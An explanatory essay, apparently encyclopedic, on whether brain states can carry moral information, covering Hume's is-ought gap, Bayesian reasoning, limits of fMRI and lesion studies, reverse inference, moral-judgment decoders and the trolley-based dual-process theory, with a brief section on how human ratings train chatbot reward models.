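# Whether moral information can come from brain states: the limits of neuroscience as a guide to moral judgment

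## What would it mean for a brain state to carry moral information?

The neuroscience of moral judgment is the study of what happens in the brain when people decide that something is right or wrong. A moral judgment is a person's verdict that an act, policy or trait is right, wrong, better or worse. A brain state is the physical condition or activity of a brain at a given time, whether or not any instrument can measure it. According to *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, by May, Workman and colleagues, research in the 1990s concentrated on patients with brain damage and other abnormalities, and brain imaging became prominent in the following decade. Few people who work on the subject doubt that brain activity varies with what a person judges and how she reached that judgment. They disagree about what this implies for ethics, especially about whether anyone could learn from a brain that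 an act is wrong, rather than only that someone thinks it is.

Take one person and one act. Maria is recovering from a knee operation. During a session her physiotherapist keeps bending the joint after she has asked him to stop, because he believes that the knee will otherwise stiffen for good. Maria judges that he acted wrongly. Suppose that a harmless device recorded her brain activity during the session and for an hour afterwards, and that an observer who has never met her now has the recording. He might hope to learn four different things from it:

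- what Maria judges (does she think the physiotherapist acted wrongly?);
- how she reached the judgment (in a flash of anger, say, or by weighing her refusal against the risk to her knee);
- whether someone in the case was suffering (was she in pain, and how much?);
- whether her judgment is correct (did the physiotherapist in fact act wrongly?).

The recording can be evidence about Maria's suffering only because she is both the judge and the person who was hurt. If a bystander had made the judgment, his brain would hold at most his impression of her pain. Maria's verdict, how she reached it and her pain are all facts about her, but on most views, whether the verdict is correct depends on what the physiotherapist did.

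Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, describes the reasoning such an observer would need as a chain. The first link runs from the recorded activity to a mental state. Sometimes that is enough, as when a doctor wants to know whether a patient is in pain. Often the observer also needs a second link, from the mental state to a fact outside it, such as from a witness's memory to the event she remembers. A memory of a red car is good evidence of a red car only so far as memories of that sort are reliable. Anyone who hopes to infer from Maria's brain that the act is wrong likewise needs a second link, from her verdict to its truth, and better recordings will not strengthen that link.

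### Information as a change in confidence

Here, moral information means anything that should change a careful person's confidence about what is right or wrong. A brightly coloured brain image might sway a committee simply by looking scientific, but that would not make it moral information, because looking scientific is not a good reason for the members to change their minds.

Bayes' theorem gives the standard account of how far confidence ought to move. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

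P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)].

P(H) is a person's confidence in a hypothesis H before she sees the evidence E, and P(H | E) is her confidence afterwards. Her confidence rises if the evidence is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and falls if the evidence is less probable.

Suppose a member of the hospital's ethics committee initially puts the probability that Maria was in severe pain at 0.5. The recording contains a pattern found in 80% of people in severe pain and in 20% of people who are not (the figures are invented). The committee member should then raise that probability to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

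So far she has learned only about pain. To learn about right and wrong, she must also have a view of how pain bears on the case. Say she is 90% confident that the physiotherapist acted wrongly if the pain was severe, and 40% confident if it was not. Before she saw the recording, her confidence that he acted wrongly was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Now it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so the recording has given her moral information in the full sense. But a colleague who thinks that Maria's refusal settles the matter, however severe her pain, would be 90% confident in either case. The recording would not change his view of the act, although he would learn as much from it about Maria's pain as his colleague did. How much moral information a brain state carries therefore depends partly on the moral views of the person who receives it.

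Maria's verdict might also influence the committee member, much as a sensible friend's opinion would. Suppose patients in Maria's position call an act wrong in 90% of the cases where it is wrong and in 60% of the cases where it is not. Starting again from 0.65, the committee member should end at about 0.74. A decoder, a statistical model that predicts a judgment or mental state from recorded brain activity, could in principle supply the verdict. But Maria can simply tell the committee member what she thinks, and if she does so sincerely, a decoder that recovers the same verdict adds nothing. Nobody could get the 90% and 60% figures from a scanner, because estimating them requires already knowing, over a range of cases, which acts were wrong.

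### From "is" to "ought"

The moral content of the committee member's calculation came from two numbers, 0.9 and 0.4, and she found neither in the recording. David Hume made the general point in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he observed that writers on morals move without comment from statements joined by "is" to statements joined by "ought", a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, Hume was claiming that nobody can validly derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises.

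One might argue that Maria's physiotherapist acted wrongly because she was in severe pain, she had asked him to stop, and he went on. All three premises may be true, and the best brain recording ever made may support the one about pain, but the conclusion does not follow from them alone. It does follow if we add the premise that it is wrong to go on causing severe pain to a competent adult who has asked you to stop. This premise is normative, meaning that it says what ought to be done or believed rather than what is the case. Even with it, the argument fails without the premise about pain.

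Hume's gap thus limits what can be derived from facts alone, but facts can still matter as much as a normative premise makes them matter. (Logicians can build trivial exceptions, such as deriving "either Maria was in pain or the physiotherapist ought to resign" from "Maria was in pain", but these don't tell anyone what to do.) Nor does the gap show that there are no moral facts, though some interpreters think Hume believed this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other readings of the passage. Some scholars take Hume to deny only that strict demonstration can reach moral conclusions, which would leave room for probable arguments. Others take him to mean that people first discover virtue and vice through feeling, and that once they have these concepts, they may draw particular moral conclusions from facts about what spectators feel. Hume often drew such conclusions himself.

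The logical reading is the one that matters for brain research. May and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about what neuroscience can do for ethics, accept its consequence, which is that neuroscience cannot settle philosophical issues without normative assumptions. Any argument that brain facts could settle moral questions, as some authors have argued, needs a normative premise, stated or not, and that premise needs its own defence.

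### Evidence for a moral fact, or part of the fact

A thermometer reading is evidence that the water in a pan is hot. The heat itself consists in the rapid motion of the water's molecules, so philosophers say that the motion constitutes the heat. This distinction between evidence for something and what constitutes it also applies to brains, and much confusion about "moral information in the brain" comes from neglecting it.

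A recording is only evidence, but the brain state it records may be part of what makes an act wrong. Many philosophers and scientists suppose that pain consists in certain activity in the nervous system. If they are right, that activity in Maria's brain makes it true that she was suffering. And if her suffering counts against what the physiotherapist did, then her brain state is among the things that make his act wrong, whether or not anyone recorded it.

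The activity behind Maria's verdict looks different. It may well constitute her judgment that he acted wrongly, but it does not seem to make his action wrong. If a sedative had left her perfectly content with the session until the next day, most people would say that he had still done whatever wrong he did. Whether they would be right depends on what moral facts are, if there are any, and philosophers disagree about that.

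Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Samuel Clarke, one of the rationalists Hume opposed, held a version of this view in which moral standards are requirements of reason. For a realist, the brain state behind Maria's verdict can at most be evidence about the physiotherapist's act. The strength of that evidence depends on whether human verdicts tend to match the moral facts, and the realist has to explain why they would. But a realist can also count suffering among the things that make acts wrong. In that case, the brain state involved in Maria's pain can help make the act wrong, even though nobody's opinion does.

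Other philosophers accept that there are moral facts but ground them in people's attitudes. In the crudest version, "he acted wrongly" just means "I disapprove of what he did". Maria's brain state would then make her statement true, the physiotherapist's brain state would make his contrary statement true, and the two would not be disagreeing. More careful versions appeal to the attitudes that a suitable spectator would have. Hume's spectator sets self-interest aside and sympathizes with each person who deals with the one being judged. Maria, sore and angry an hour after the session, is not in that position, so her brain activity at that moment is poor evidence of the attitudes that count. Brain evidence is most relevant on views of this kind, because they take moral facts to be facts about minds. But they still need an account of whose attitudes count and under what conditions, which a brain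 scan cannot provide.

Expressivists deny that moral judgments describe facts. When Maria says that the physiotherapist acted wrongly, she voices disapproval, and according to emotivism, the early version of the view, what she says is neither true nor false. Later expressivists allow people to call moral judgments true or correct, but hold that anyone who does this is endorsing the attitude the judgment expresses. If they are right, an observer with a perfect recording could know Maria's attitude completely, but there would be no separate moral fact for it to be evidence of. If he asks whether her judgment is correct, he is asking whether to share her disapproval, and he has to answer for himself. Learning that she was in pain may still change his answer, as it would for anyone with ordinary sympathies.

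### What the instruments measure

The device in Maria's case is imaginary. Researchers who study moral judgment have mostly used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), electroencephalography (EEG) and studies of patients with brain lesions, and each gives a different kind of evidence.

An fMRI scanner tracks oxygen in the blood. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, more oxygenated blood flows to it, and the scanner can detect the change because oxygenated and deoxygenated blood differ magnetically. The review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* therefore classes the signal as a correlate of neural activity, not a measure of it. The signal is also slow, peaking four to five seconds after the neurons fire according to *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*, and after about six according to *Modulation of the neuronal response in human primary visual cortex*. A volunteer who reads a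 question and answers it within three seconds has finished judging before the blood response to her reading peaks. But fMRI can map the whole brain in three dimensions, with detail that can go below a millimetre. The signal may also track neural activity less closely than textbooks suggest. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reported places where the signal and the tissue's use of oxygen moved in opposite directions. It is still uncertain how common such places are, because estimates of oxygen use in small volumes of tissue are noisy.

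EEG measures the brain's electric field through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, so researchers can study the order of events during a judgment. It is much worse at locating them, because a single electrode picks up activity from an area of about ten square centimetres.

With both methods, the experimenter sets a task and records what the brain does. She can conclude that the task caused the activity, but not that the judgment depended on it, because the activity might be a by-product. In this sense the evidence is correlational. Lesion studies provide causal evidence. Researchers test what patients can no longer do after a stroke, tumour or injury has destroyed some brain tissue. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* that this method can identify regions that are necessary for a function,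 whereas imaging finds regions that are merely involved in it. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that damage to one region may be enough to impair a function even if damage elsewhere would impair it too. Timing is of little use in lesion studies, because researchers usually see patients long after the injury, when the brain has had time to adapt. Magnetic stimulation and drugs also provide causal evidence, because experimenters can use them to interfere briefly and deliberately with healthy brains.

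May and colleagues describe a well-known pattern in adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These patients generally answer questions about hypothetical choices normally, but struggle to decide what to do in their own situations. This comparison is evidence about what the region contributes to decisions, but it could not show whether the patients' answers, or anyone else's, are right.

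### Reverse inference

Suppose the observer finds strong activity in Maria's amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, and says that she judged out of fear. He has made a reverse inference, inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region associated with it. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), set out the form of the argument: in this study, region Z was active; in other studies, region Z was active when people engaged in process X; so people in this study engaged in process X. As a deduction, this is invalid because it affirms the consequent. It would be valid only if Z were active when, and only when, X took place. The amygdala is far less specific than that, since researchers have linked it to motivation and reward as well as fear.

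An invalid deduction can still be decent evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how strong that evidence is. He chose a favourable case, inferring language use from activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech. He drew 3,222 experimental comparisons from a database of published imaging work. The region was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language (166 of 869) and 8.5% of those that did not (199 of 2,353). The first rate is about 2.3 times the second, so someone who began with a probability of 0.5 that a task engaged language should move to 0.69 on seeing the activity. Someone who began at 0.2 should move only to 0.36.

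By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a ratio above 10 is strong. Poldrack's ratio rose to 4.5 when he shrank the region to a cube four millimetres wide, and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to forty. So one of the best-known pairings of region and function in neuroscience gives modest support at best. The regions that appear in studies of moral judgment are less closely associated with a single function than Broca's area is.

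This matters for the question of how Maria reached her verdict because much of the imaging work on moral judgment has relied on reverse inference. The dual-process theory, which holds that moral judgments come from one fast, automatic kind of process and one slow, controlled kind, drew some of its early support from activity in regions that researchers associated with emotion. Poldrack thought this case was better than most because response times also supported the theory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, is much harsher, arguing that these regions take part in too many processes for their activity to indicate any one of them. May and colleagues credit the philosopher Edouard Machery with the defence that a reverse inference is legitimate when the activity is more likely on one theory than on its rival. This is the Bayesian point again, and applying it requires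 probabilities that nobody has for most moral tasks.

All of this also applies to evidence other than brain scans. As Chandler notes, people smile when they are uneasy as well as when they are amused, so a smile is only weak evidence of amusement. Observers still read faces fairly well because they have had a lifetime of practice with many people in many settings. Chandler's other worry is harder to dismiss in Maria's case. Researchers usually link a pattern to a mental state by averaging over a group, and those averages may not fit the one woman the observer is trying to understand. *Neuromoral Diversity* (Holtzman, 2017) collects examples, including a study in which a frontal region responded more to stories of direct physical harm than to less personal wrongs in American participants but showed no such difference in Korean participants. If the observer has only American data and Maria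 is from Seoul, his percentages may be wrong.

### How human ratings become a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots collect human verdicts on a large scale without using brain scanners. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the chatbot produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second system, the reward model, to score answers so that the differences in score predict which answer people choose. A common formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The scores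 are the training signal, which is what the chatbot learns from. When the requests concern right and wrong, that signal is built from people's moral judgments. If most of the raters share a moral mistake, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will reproduce it. A brain recording used in place of the rater's click would be another way of finding out what the rater prefers.

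## What can brain scans reveal about a moral judgment?

Researchers could use a decoder to identify a person's moral verdict from a brain scan without her stating it, but they can build one only from verdicts that people have already given. They scan volunteers who read about various acts and rate how wrong each one is, then look for patterns of brain activity that accompany high or low ratings.

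### How researchers build a decoder

In brain-scan studies of moral judgment, volunteers usually lie in a scanner and read short stories, which psychologists call vignettes. *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations* (Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical set-up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Each volunteer read 60 stories addressed to "you", 48 about moral violations and 12 about neutral events. In one story, you have sex with your sibling. Some volunteers read that you knew who your partner was, and others read that you failed to recognize a long-lost sibling. The background, action, outcome and intention appeared one after another over 18 seconds. The volunteer then had four seconds to rate the act from 1 (not at all morally wrong) to 4 (very morally wrong).

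Next, the researchers turn the scanner's output into maps. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, which in this study measured three by three by four millimetres. Because the blood response is slow, responses to events close together in time overlap. The researchers therefore use a statistical model to estimate how strongly each voxel responded to each story, allowing for head movements and drift in the signal. Each story now has a rating and a map, which is a list of tens of thousands of numbers.

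Fitting the decoder means finding a rule that turns maps into ratings. A common choice is a weighted sum:

predicted rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ is the response of the first voxel, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. A computer finds the weights that bring the predictions close to the ratings people gave. With so many weights and only a few dozen stories per person, this is too easy. Some set of weights will reproduce any ratings at all, including ratings drawn from a hat. Researchers therefore penalize large weights, and they don't judge a decoder by how well it fits the data it came from.

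Researchers test a decoder on data they didn't use to fit it. They might fit it to everyone except one volunteer, predict her ratings from her brain maps, and repeat this for each volunteer. A stricter test uses a new group of people, ideally in another laboratory with another scanner. Researchers often report the result as a correlation, which is 1 when the predictions and ratings rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Both tests often reuse the same stories, so a decoder can do well partly by detecting what kind of story someone is reading.

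Researchers use whole patterns because single regions carry little of the signal. In *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions*, activity in two neighbouring regions towards the back of the brain rose with volunteers' ratings of wrongness, but neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of places tested. Wasserman and colleagues also point out that a region can respond equally strongly to two kinds of act while its voxels respond in different patterns. Averaging over the region would hide that difference.

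### Intended and accidental harm

In *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions* (2013), Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues looked for a difference of this sort. People usually judge intended harm more harshly than accidental harm, which requires working out what the agent believed and wanted. Several brain regions support this reasoning, including the right temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind the right ear.

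In three experiments, Koster-Hale and colleagues found that this region's voxel patterns for intended and accidental harm differed reliably in adults without autism. Individual differences in the patterns also predicted differences in people's moral judgments. Both effects were specific to this region. In adults with autism, the patterns for the two kinds of harm did not differ.

Despite the paper's title, the patterns directly distinguished whether the harm in the story was intended. The link to verdicts came from comparing people with one another. Even so, an observer who knows that someone registered the agent's intention knows something about how she reached her verdict, though not how much intention ought to count.

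Chakroff, Dungan and colleagues (2015), in *When minds matter for moral judgment*, found that brain patterns carried information about intent for harmful acts such as assault but not for impure acts such as incest. This fits behavioural evidence that intent plays a key role when people judge harm but not when they judge impurity. Someone who thinks it isn't wrong to commit incest unknowingly need not change her mind because of this result. She can accept that most people's brains show little sign of distinguishing accidental from deliberate incest and still hold that people ought to distinguish them.

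### One kind of judgment or several

A general decoder for wrongness makes sense only if judgments about different wrongs have something in common in the brain. Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues tested this in *Is Morality Unified?* (2011) with 38 adults and 56 scenarios, 14 each about physical harm, dishonesty, sexual disgust and morally neutral events. Each scenario scrolled past for 22 seconds, then the volunteer pressed one button to answer "wrong" or "not wrong" and another to show their confidence.

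Different kinds of wrong engaged different brain networks. Dishonest acts were associated with activity in regions linked to thinking about other minds, disgusting acts with regions linked to emotion, and harmful acts with regions linked to understanding actions. These labels depend on reverse inference. Only the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, was more active for all three kinds of wrong than for neutral scenarios. But it was also more active for dishonest and harmful scenarios that volunteers judged not to be wrong, so its activity does not show whether someone judged an act to be wrong.

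Parkinson and colleagues deliberately chose moral scenarios that split opinion, with between 30% and 70% of people in pilot tests calling each one wrong. This let them compare brain activity for "wrong" and "not wrong" verdicts on the same sort of act. These differences were much less robust than the differences between scenarios about harm, dishonesty and disgust. At the level of whole regions, brain activity distinguished what a story was about more readily than what the reader concluded.

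In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 volunteers as they judged vignettes based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Violations of these foundations engaged regions that people use to think about other minds more than breaches of convention did, but each foundation also had its own pattern of activity across the cortex. According to an account of the study from UC Santa Barbara, where Hopp did the work, an algorithm could reliably identify which foundation a person was judging. Hopp concluded that the view that morality is one thing and the view that it is many are compatible. The algorithm is of limited use for reading verdicts, however, because detecting that someone is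 thinking about cheating is different from detecting whether she condemns it.

### Predicting how wrong an act seems

In the 2025 preprint *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues made the largest attempt to decode the verdict itself. They fitted a decoder to the ratings of 64 volunteers in Santa Barbara, apparently the same people as in the 2023 study, and tested it on 87 others in three new cohorts. No journal appears to have published a peer-reviewed version.

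| Cohort | People | Correlation, everyone pooled | The same without the occipital lobe | Average correlation within one person | Typical error, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara, used for fitting | 64 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Santa Barbara, new | 30 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.80 or 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Duke University | 27 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| University of Amsterdam | 30 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 1.03 |

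The figures for the first cohort come from cross-validation, in which the researchers predicted ratings they had not used to fit the decoder. For the second cohort, they give the within-person correlation as 0.80 in one place and 0.90 in another. The results change little when the occipital lobe, which processes vision, is left out, so the decoder can't depend mainly on what the volunteers saw on the screen.

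The gap between the pooled and within-person correlations needs explaining, because the within-person ones alone would make reading verdicts look like a nearly solved problem. For their picture experiments, Hopp and colleagues describe estimating one brain map per rating level for each volunteer, in effect averaging the responses to everything she rated 1, then everything she rated 2, and so on. The error margins they report for the vignettes are what one comparison per person would produce, which suggests that they did the same there. If so, each within-person correlation rests on about four points, and averaging has already removed much of the noise from each point.

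A within-person correlation is also unaffected by differences in baseline between people. For acts rated 1, 2, 3 and 4, a decoder might predict 1.2, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.1 for one volunteer and 2.9, 3.1, 3.6 and 3.8 for another. The correlation within each volunteer is 0.98, but pooling their data lowers it to 0.39, because every prediction for the second volunteer is higher than every prediction for the first, even though their ratings are identical.

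The decoder is good at ranking one person's averaged responses but poor at estimating how wrong that person thinks an act is. Its typical error was 1.10 points at Duke and 1.03 in Amsterdam. Guessing 2.5 every time, without using the brain data, would give a typical error of about 1.12 points if each volunteer contributed one map per rating level.

Hopp and colleagues also had the decoder choose the higher of two rating levels from the same person, where guessing would be right half the time. In the three new cohorts, it was right for 90% to 100% of people when the ratings were 1 and 4, and for 96% or 97% when they were 2 and 3, but for only 59% to 80% when they were 1 and 2. This pattern would be expected if the decoder mainly separates acts that people more or less excuse from acts they condemn.

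The wrongness decoder seems to detect more than unpleasantness. An older decoder for negative emotion predicted the wrongness ratings with pooled correlations between 0.16 and 0.46, and a decoder for disgust reached at most 0.15. The wrongness decoder also could not predict how bad people felt when looking at unpleasant pictures (0.04) or how disgusted they were by disgusting ones (0.03).

The decoder may be detecting types of story, which is harder to rule out. In *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (2026), Hopp, Youk and colleagues released data from four studies in which everyone rated the same set of standardized vignettes. If nearly all readers condemn violations of sanctity but don't much mind bad manners, a decoder can predict a reader's rating from the topic alone.

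The preprint's results for individual vignettes leave this possibility open. Hopp and colleagues compared the decoder's average output for each vignette with the vignette's average rating. In the new cohorts the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.83, or from 0.45 to 0.72 when breaches of convention were excluded. Correlations within single categories varied widely. For sanctity they were 0.95 at Duke, 0.79 in Santa Barbara and 0.51 in Amsterdam, while for fairness they were 0.88, 0.28 and 0.04. The Duke volunteers also read 30 vignettes from six areas not used to fit the decoder. For these, the correlation was very strong for reciprocity (0.93) but absent for family (−0.08). Each category contained only a few vignettes, so chance may account for much of this variation. A better test would compare people who read the same story and reach opposite verdicts, as Parkinson and colleagues did.

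The preprint provides some evidence that different kinds of moral judgment share a component. The general decoder reached within-person correlations of 0.77 to 0.90 across the moral categories, while decoders for single categories reached −0.03 to 0.62 when tested on their own category. The general decoder was also trained on several times as much data, which may explain part of its advantage.

### Judged wrongness and actual wrongness

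In all these experiments, the decoder's target was what volunteers thought. Parkinson and colleagues counted an act as a transgression only for volunteers who called it wrong, so the same scenario could be a transgression in one person's data and not in another's. Hopp, Youk and colleagues likewise describe their target as "subjective, graded moral judgments". The researchers did not give the computer a list of acts that really are wrong, and writing one would have meant taking sides in ethics.

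Suppose someone had scanned a group of Liverpool merchants in 1750 while they read about buying slaves, and most of them rated it permissible. A decoder trained to predict their ratings from the scans would predict that the next merchant would rate it permissible too. Its predictions would be accurate, but they would be no evidence that the slave trade was permissible.

How often a decoder is right about an act therefore depends on how often the person is right. Take Maria, the patient with the bad knee, and suppose that she judges many cases, each with two possible verdicts of which one is correct. A decoder matches 85% of her verdicts, and its errors are independent of hers. It is then right whenever it matches a correct verdict or misreads a mistaken one:

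P(decoder is right) = p × 0.85 + (1 − p) × 0.15,

where p is the proportion of cases in which Maria is right. Suppose that she is right in 95% of simple cases, which have one dominant moral consideration, and in 60% of hard cases, in which several considerations conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. (These percentages are invented too.) In simple cases the decoder is right 0.8075 + 0.0075 = 81.5% of the time. In hard cases it is right 0.51 + 0.06 = 57% of the time.

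Maria does better than the decoder in both kinds of case, as she would with any p above one half. A flawless decoder would only match her, so perfecting the 85% decoder would raise its accuracy by 13.5 percentage points in simple cases but only three in hard cases, where better moral information would be most welcome.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. The decoder agrees with Maria in 85% of hard cases, but its accuracy also depends on how often she is right in the other 15%. If she were wrong in all of those, the decoder would be right in 75% of hard cases and would easily outperform her. If she were right in all of them, it would be right in 45%.

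One fairly ordinary way a decoder could be more accurate than a single report is by averaging out random mistakes. Suppose Maria has a settled view of each case, but 10% of the time her answer departs from it at random because she is tired or has misread a word. These slips don't match any stable pattern in her brain, so they tend to cancel out when a decoder is fitted to many of her answers. The decoder might then match her settled view more often than any one of her answers does.

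A cheaper method is to ask her again. If her slips are independent, taking the majority of three answers reduces their rate from 10% to 2.8%. But this improves her accuracy only slightly in hard cases, where she is least reliable. If her settled view is right in 60% of them, a single answer is right in 58% and the majority of three in just over 59%, and asking more times cannot raise that above 60%.

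The remaining errors aren't random, so averaging doesn't remove them. If Maria consistently gives too little weight to people she will never meet, all her answers contain that mistake and the decoder will reproduce it. Pooling answers from many people tends to cancel errors peculiar to one of them, but it doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares, as with the merchants.

### Differences between people

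Pooling also requires that different brains represent the same verdict in similar ways, and there is evidence that they often don't. Holtzman, who collected the comparison of American and Korean participants, also describes variation within countries. When people watched others interact in morally charged scenes, those who were more sensitive to injustice showed different activity in the right temporoparietal junction and different coupling between it and other regions. In one study, the severity of moral judgments correlated with activity in the posterior cingulate gyrus and insula in women, and more closely with activity in the inferior parietal lobe in men. In another, electrical stimulation of the ventral prefrontal cortex changed women's judgments about harms that increase overall welfare, but not men's.

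In their 2023 study, Hopp and colleagues also found that volunteers' brain responses to the moral foundations varied with their liberal or conservative orientation.

The absence of an expected pattern in a brain scan does not necessarily mean that a person's moral judgment is defective. Koster-Hale and colleagues did not find the usual difference between responses to intended and accidental harm in the right temporoparietal junction of adults with autism. But Wasserman and colleagues found no difference between adults with and without autism when they mapped how similarly the brain responds to different violations. Their 39 participants included 14 adults with autism, and their data overlapped with the data from the Koster-Hale study. The choice of analysis can therefore affect whether two groups appear to process morality differently.

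Fitting a separate decoder to each person, as Hopp and colleagues did for the 64 volunteers in their first cohort, avoids the need for brains to be alike. But an observer who wants to read Maria's verdict from her recording must first scan her while she rates many other acts. The reading then depends on her judgment of the physiotherapist resembling those earlier judgments.

### Beyond the vignette

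The moral judgments people make in a scanner may not much resemble the ones they make in everyday life. In *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) pooled 50 fMRI articles with samples of 7 to 73 people. They classified all the stimuli as either "statements" or "scenarios". Some scenarios were pictures or videos, but most were short texts. Those used by Parkinson and colleagues averaged about 45 words.

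Short texts suit brain scanning, which needs many similar events with known timing, but they leave out much of what makes moral questions difficult. Parkinson and colleagues told their pilot participants to accept the details of each scenario as given. Outside the laboratory, people often disagree because they don't know the details, such as whether Maria's knee really would have stiffened. The researchers also kept a moral scenario only if at least 80% of the pilot participants thought it fitted its intended category and no more than 20% thought it fitted either of the others. This kept the categories distinct, but it would probably exclude a doctor who lies to spare a patient pain, since many people would call that both dishonest and harmful. The scenarios they used still divided opinion, but each involved mainly one kind of moral consideration.

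Of the 50 imaging articles that Fu and colleagues pooled, 22 used dilemmas, in which moral considerations conflict. But Koster-Hale, Hopp and their colleagues fitted their decoders to plain transgressions, and such decoders probably would not work on dilemmas. Fu and colleagues found that dilemmas engaged the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction more, while tasks without a dilemma engaged the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex more. They used a lenient statistical threshold for this comparison, so the exact regions are uncertain. If dilemmas do engage the brain differently, decoder weights that work for a straightforward case of cheating may not work for a choice between two serious harms.

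In *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference* (2026), Chen, Santavirta and colleagues scanned 96 people while they watched a 70-minute film set in the Finnish Civil War instead of responding to vignettes. The viewers' only task was to watch attentively. Another 43 people watched the film in eight-second clips and each rated the clips for 10 of 20 features, such as harm, loyalty, betrayal and respect for authority. The average ratings fell into four clusters, which the researchers called virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. Each cluster had its own pattern of activity in the brains of the people scanned, and the temporoparietal junction and inferior parietal lobe were active for all four.

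The film is far closer to life than a 45-word scenario, but it is only one film, and its labels came from people other than the viewers. These raters were younger than the viewers on average (25 versus 31), and 35 of the 43 were women, compared with about half of the viewers. Even if the groups had matched, the maps would show only how a typical viewer's brain responds to moments that other people found cruel or loyal, not what any particular viewer concluded about the characters.

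Chen and colleagues also assume that there is "no objective right or wrong in the nature". Their data are not evidence for or against this, so a moral realist could accept every map in the paper. To study individual verdicts, they would have had to stop the film and ask each viewer for one, which would have turned watching back into a rating task.

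## Do different brain processes produce different moral judgments?

Maria might have condemned her physiotherapist in anger or after reflection. Dual-process theory, which the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues developed in the early 2000s, predicts that these two ways of judging will often lead to different verdicts. Most of the evidence for and against it comes from imaginary cases in which someone can kill one person to save several others.

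### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead. You can save them by hitting a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say you may hit the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him onto the track. He will die, but his body will stop the trolley. Most people say you may not push him.

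Both choices trade one life for five, so philosophers have long looked for a moral difference between them. One proposal is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means of saving the others, while the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) describes a case that counts against this proposal. Suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Hitting the switch now uses that person as a means too, but most people still approve.

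Greene asked what causes people to answer as they do and left it to philosophers to look for a justification. He called his conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The wording of the cases can also matter. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that in the switch dilemma Greene's volunteers read, they were driving the trolley. Judith Jarvis Thomson, one of the philosophers who made these cases famous, came to think that a driver may turn the trolley but a bystander may not.

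### Two processes in competition

Greene proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional response, but the thought of hitting a switch does not. He and his colleagues later extended this into a general theory, in which an automatic, emotional process tends to produce deontological judgments, the kind people usually defend by appealing to duties or rights, such as refusing to push the stranger. A slower, controlled process tends to produce consequentialist judgments, which psychologists often call "utilitarian" and which people usually defend by appealing to the best overall outcome. The two processes compete when they lead to different answers.

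As a simplified causal model, let *e* be the strength of a person's emotional response against an act and *c* the strength of the support that controlled reasoning gives it. She approves of the act if *c* is greater than *e*. The sum of five lives against one is the same in both dilemmas, so *c* is similar, but *e* is much larger on the footbridge. The model makes four predictions:

- Dilemmas like the footbridge should engage brain regions involved in emotion, and consequentialist answers to them should engage regions involved in cognitive control.
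- Approving of the push should take longer than refusing, because the person has to overcome *e*. Hitting the switch should show no such difference.
- A distracting mental task, which psychologists call cognitive load, should reduce *c*. Consequentialist answers should become slower or rarer, while deontological answers should not change.
- Brain damage that weakens *e* should make consequentialist answers more common.

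*Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2013) points out that someone can reach a consequentialist answer through either unusually strong cognitive control or unusually weak feeling. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

### The early experiments

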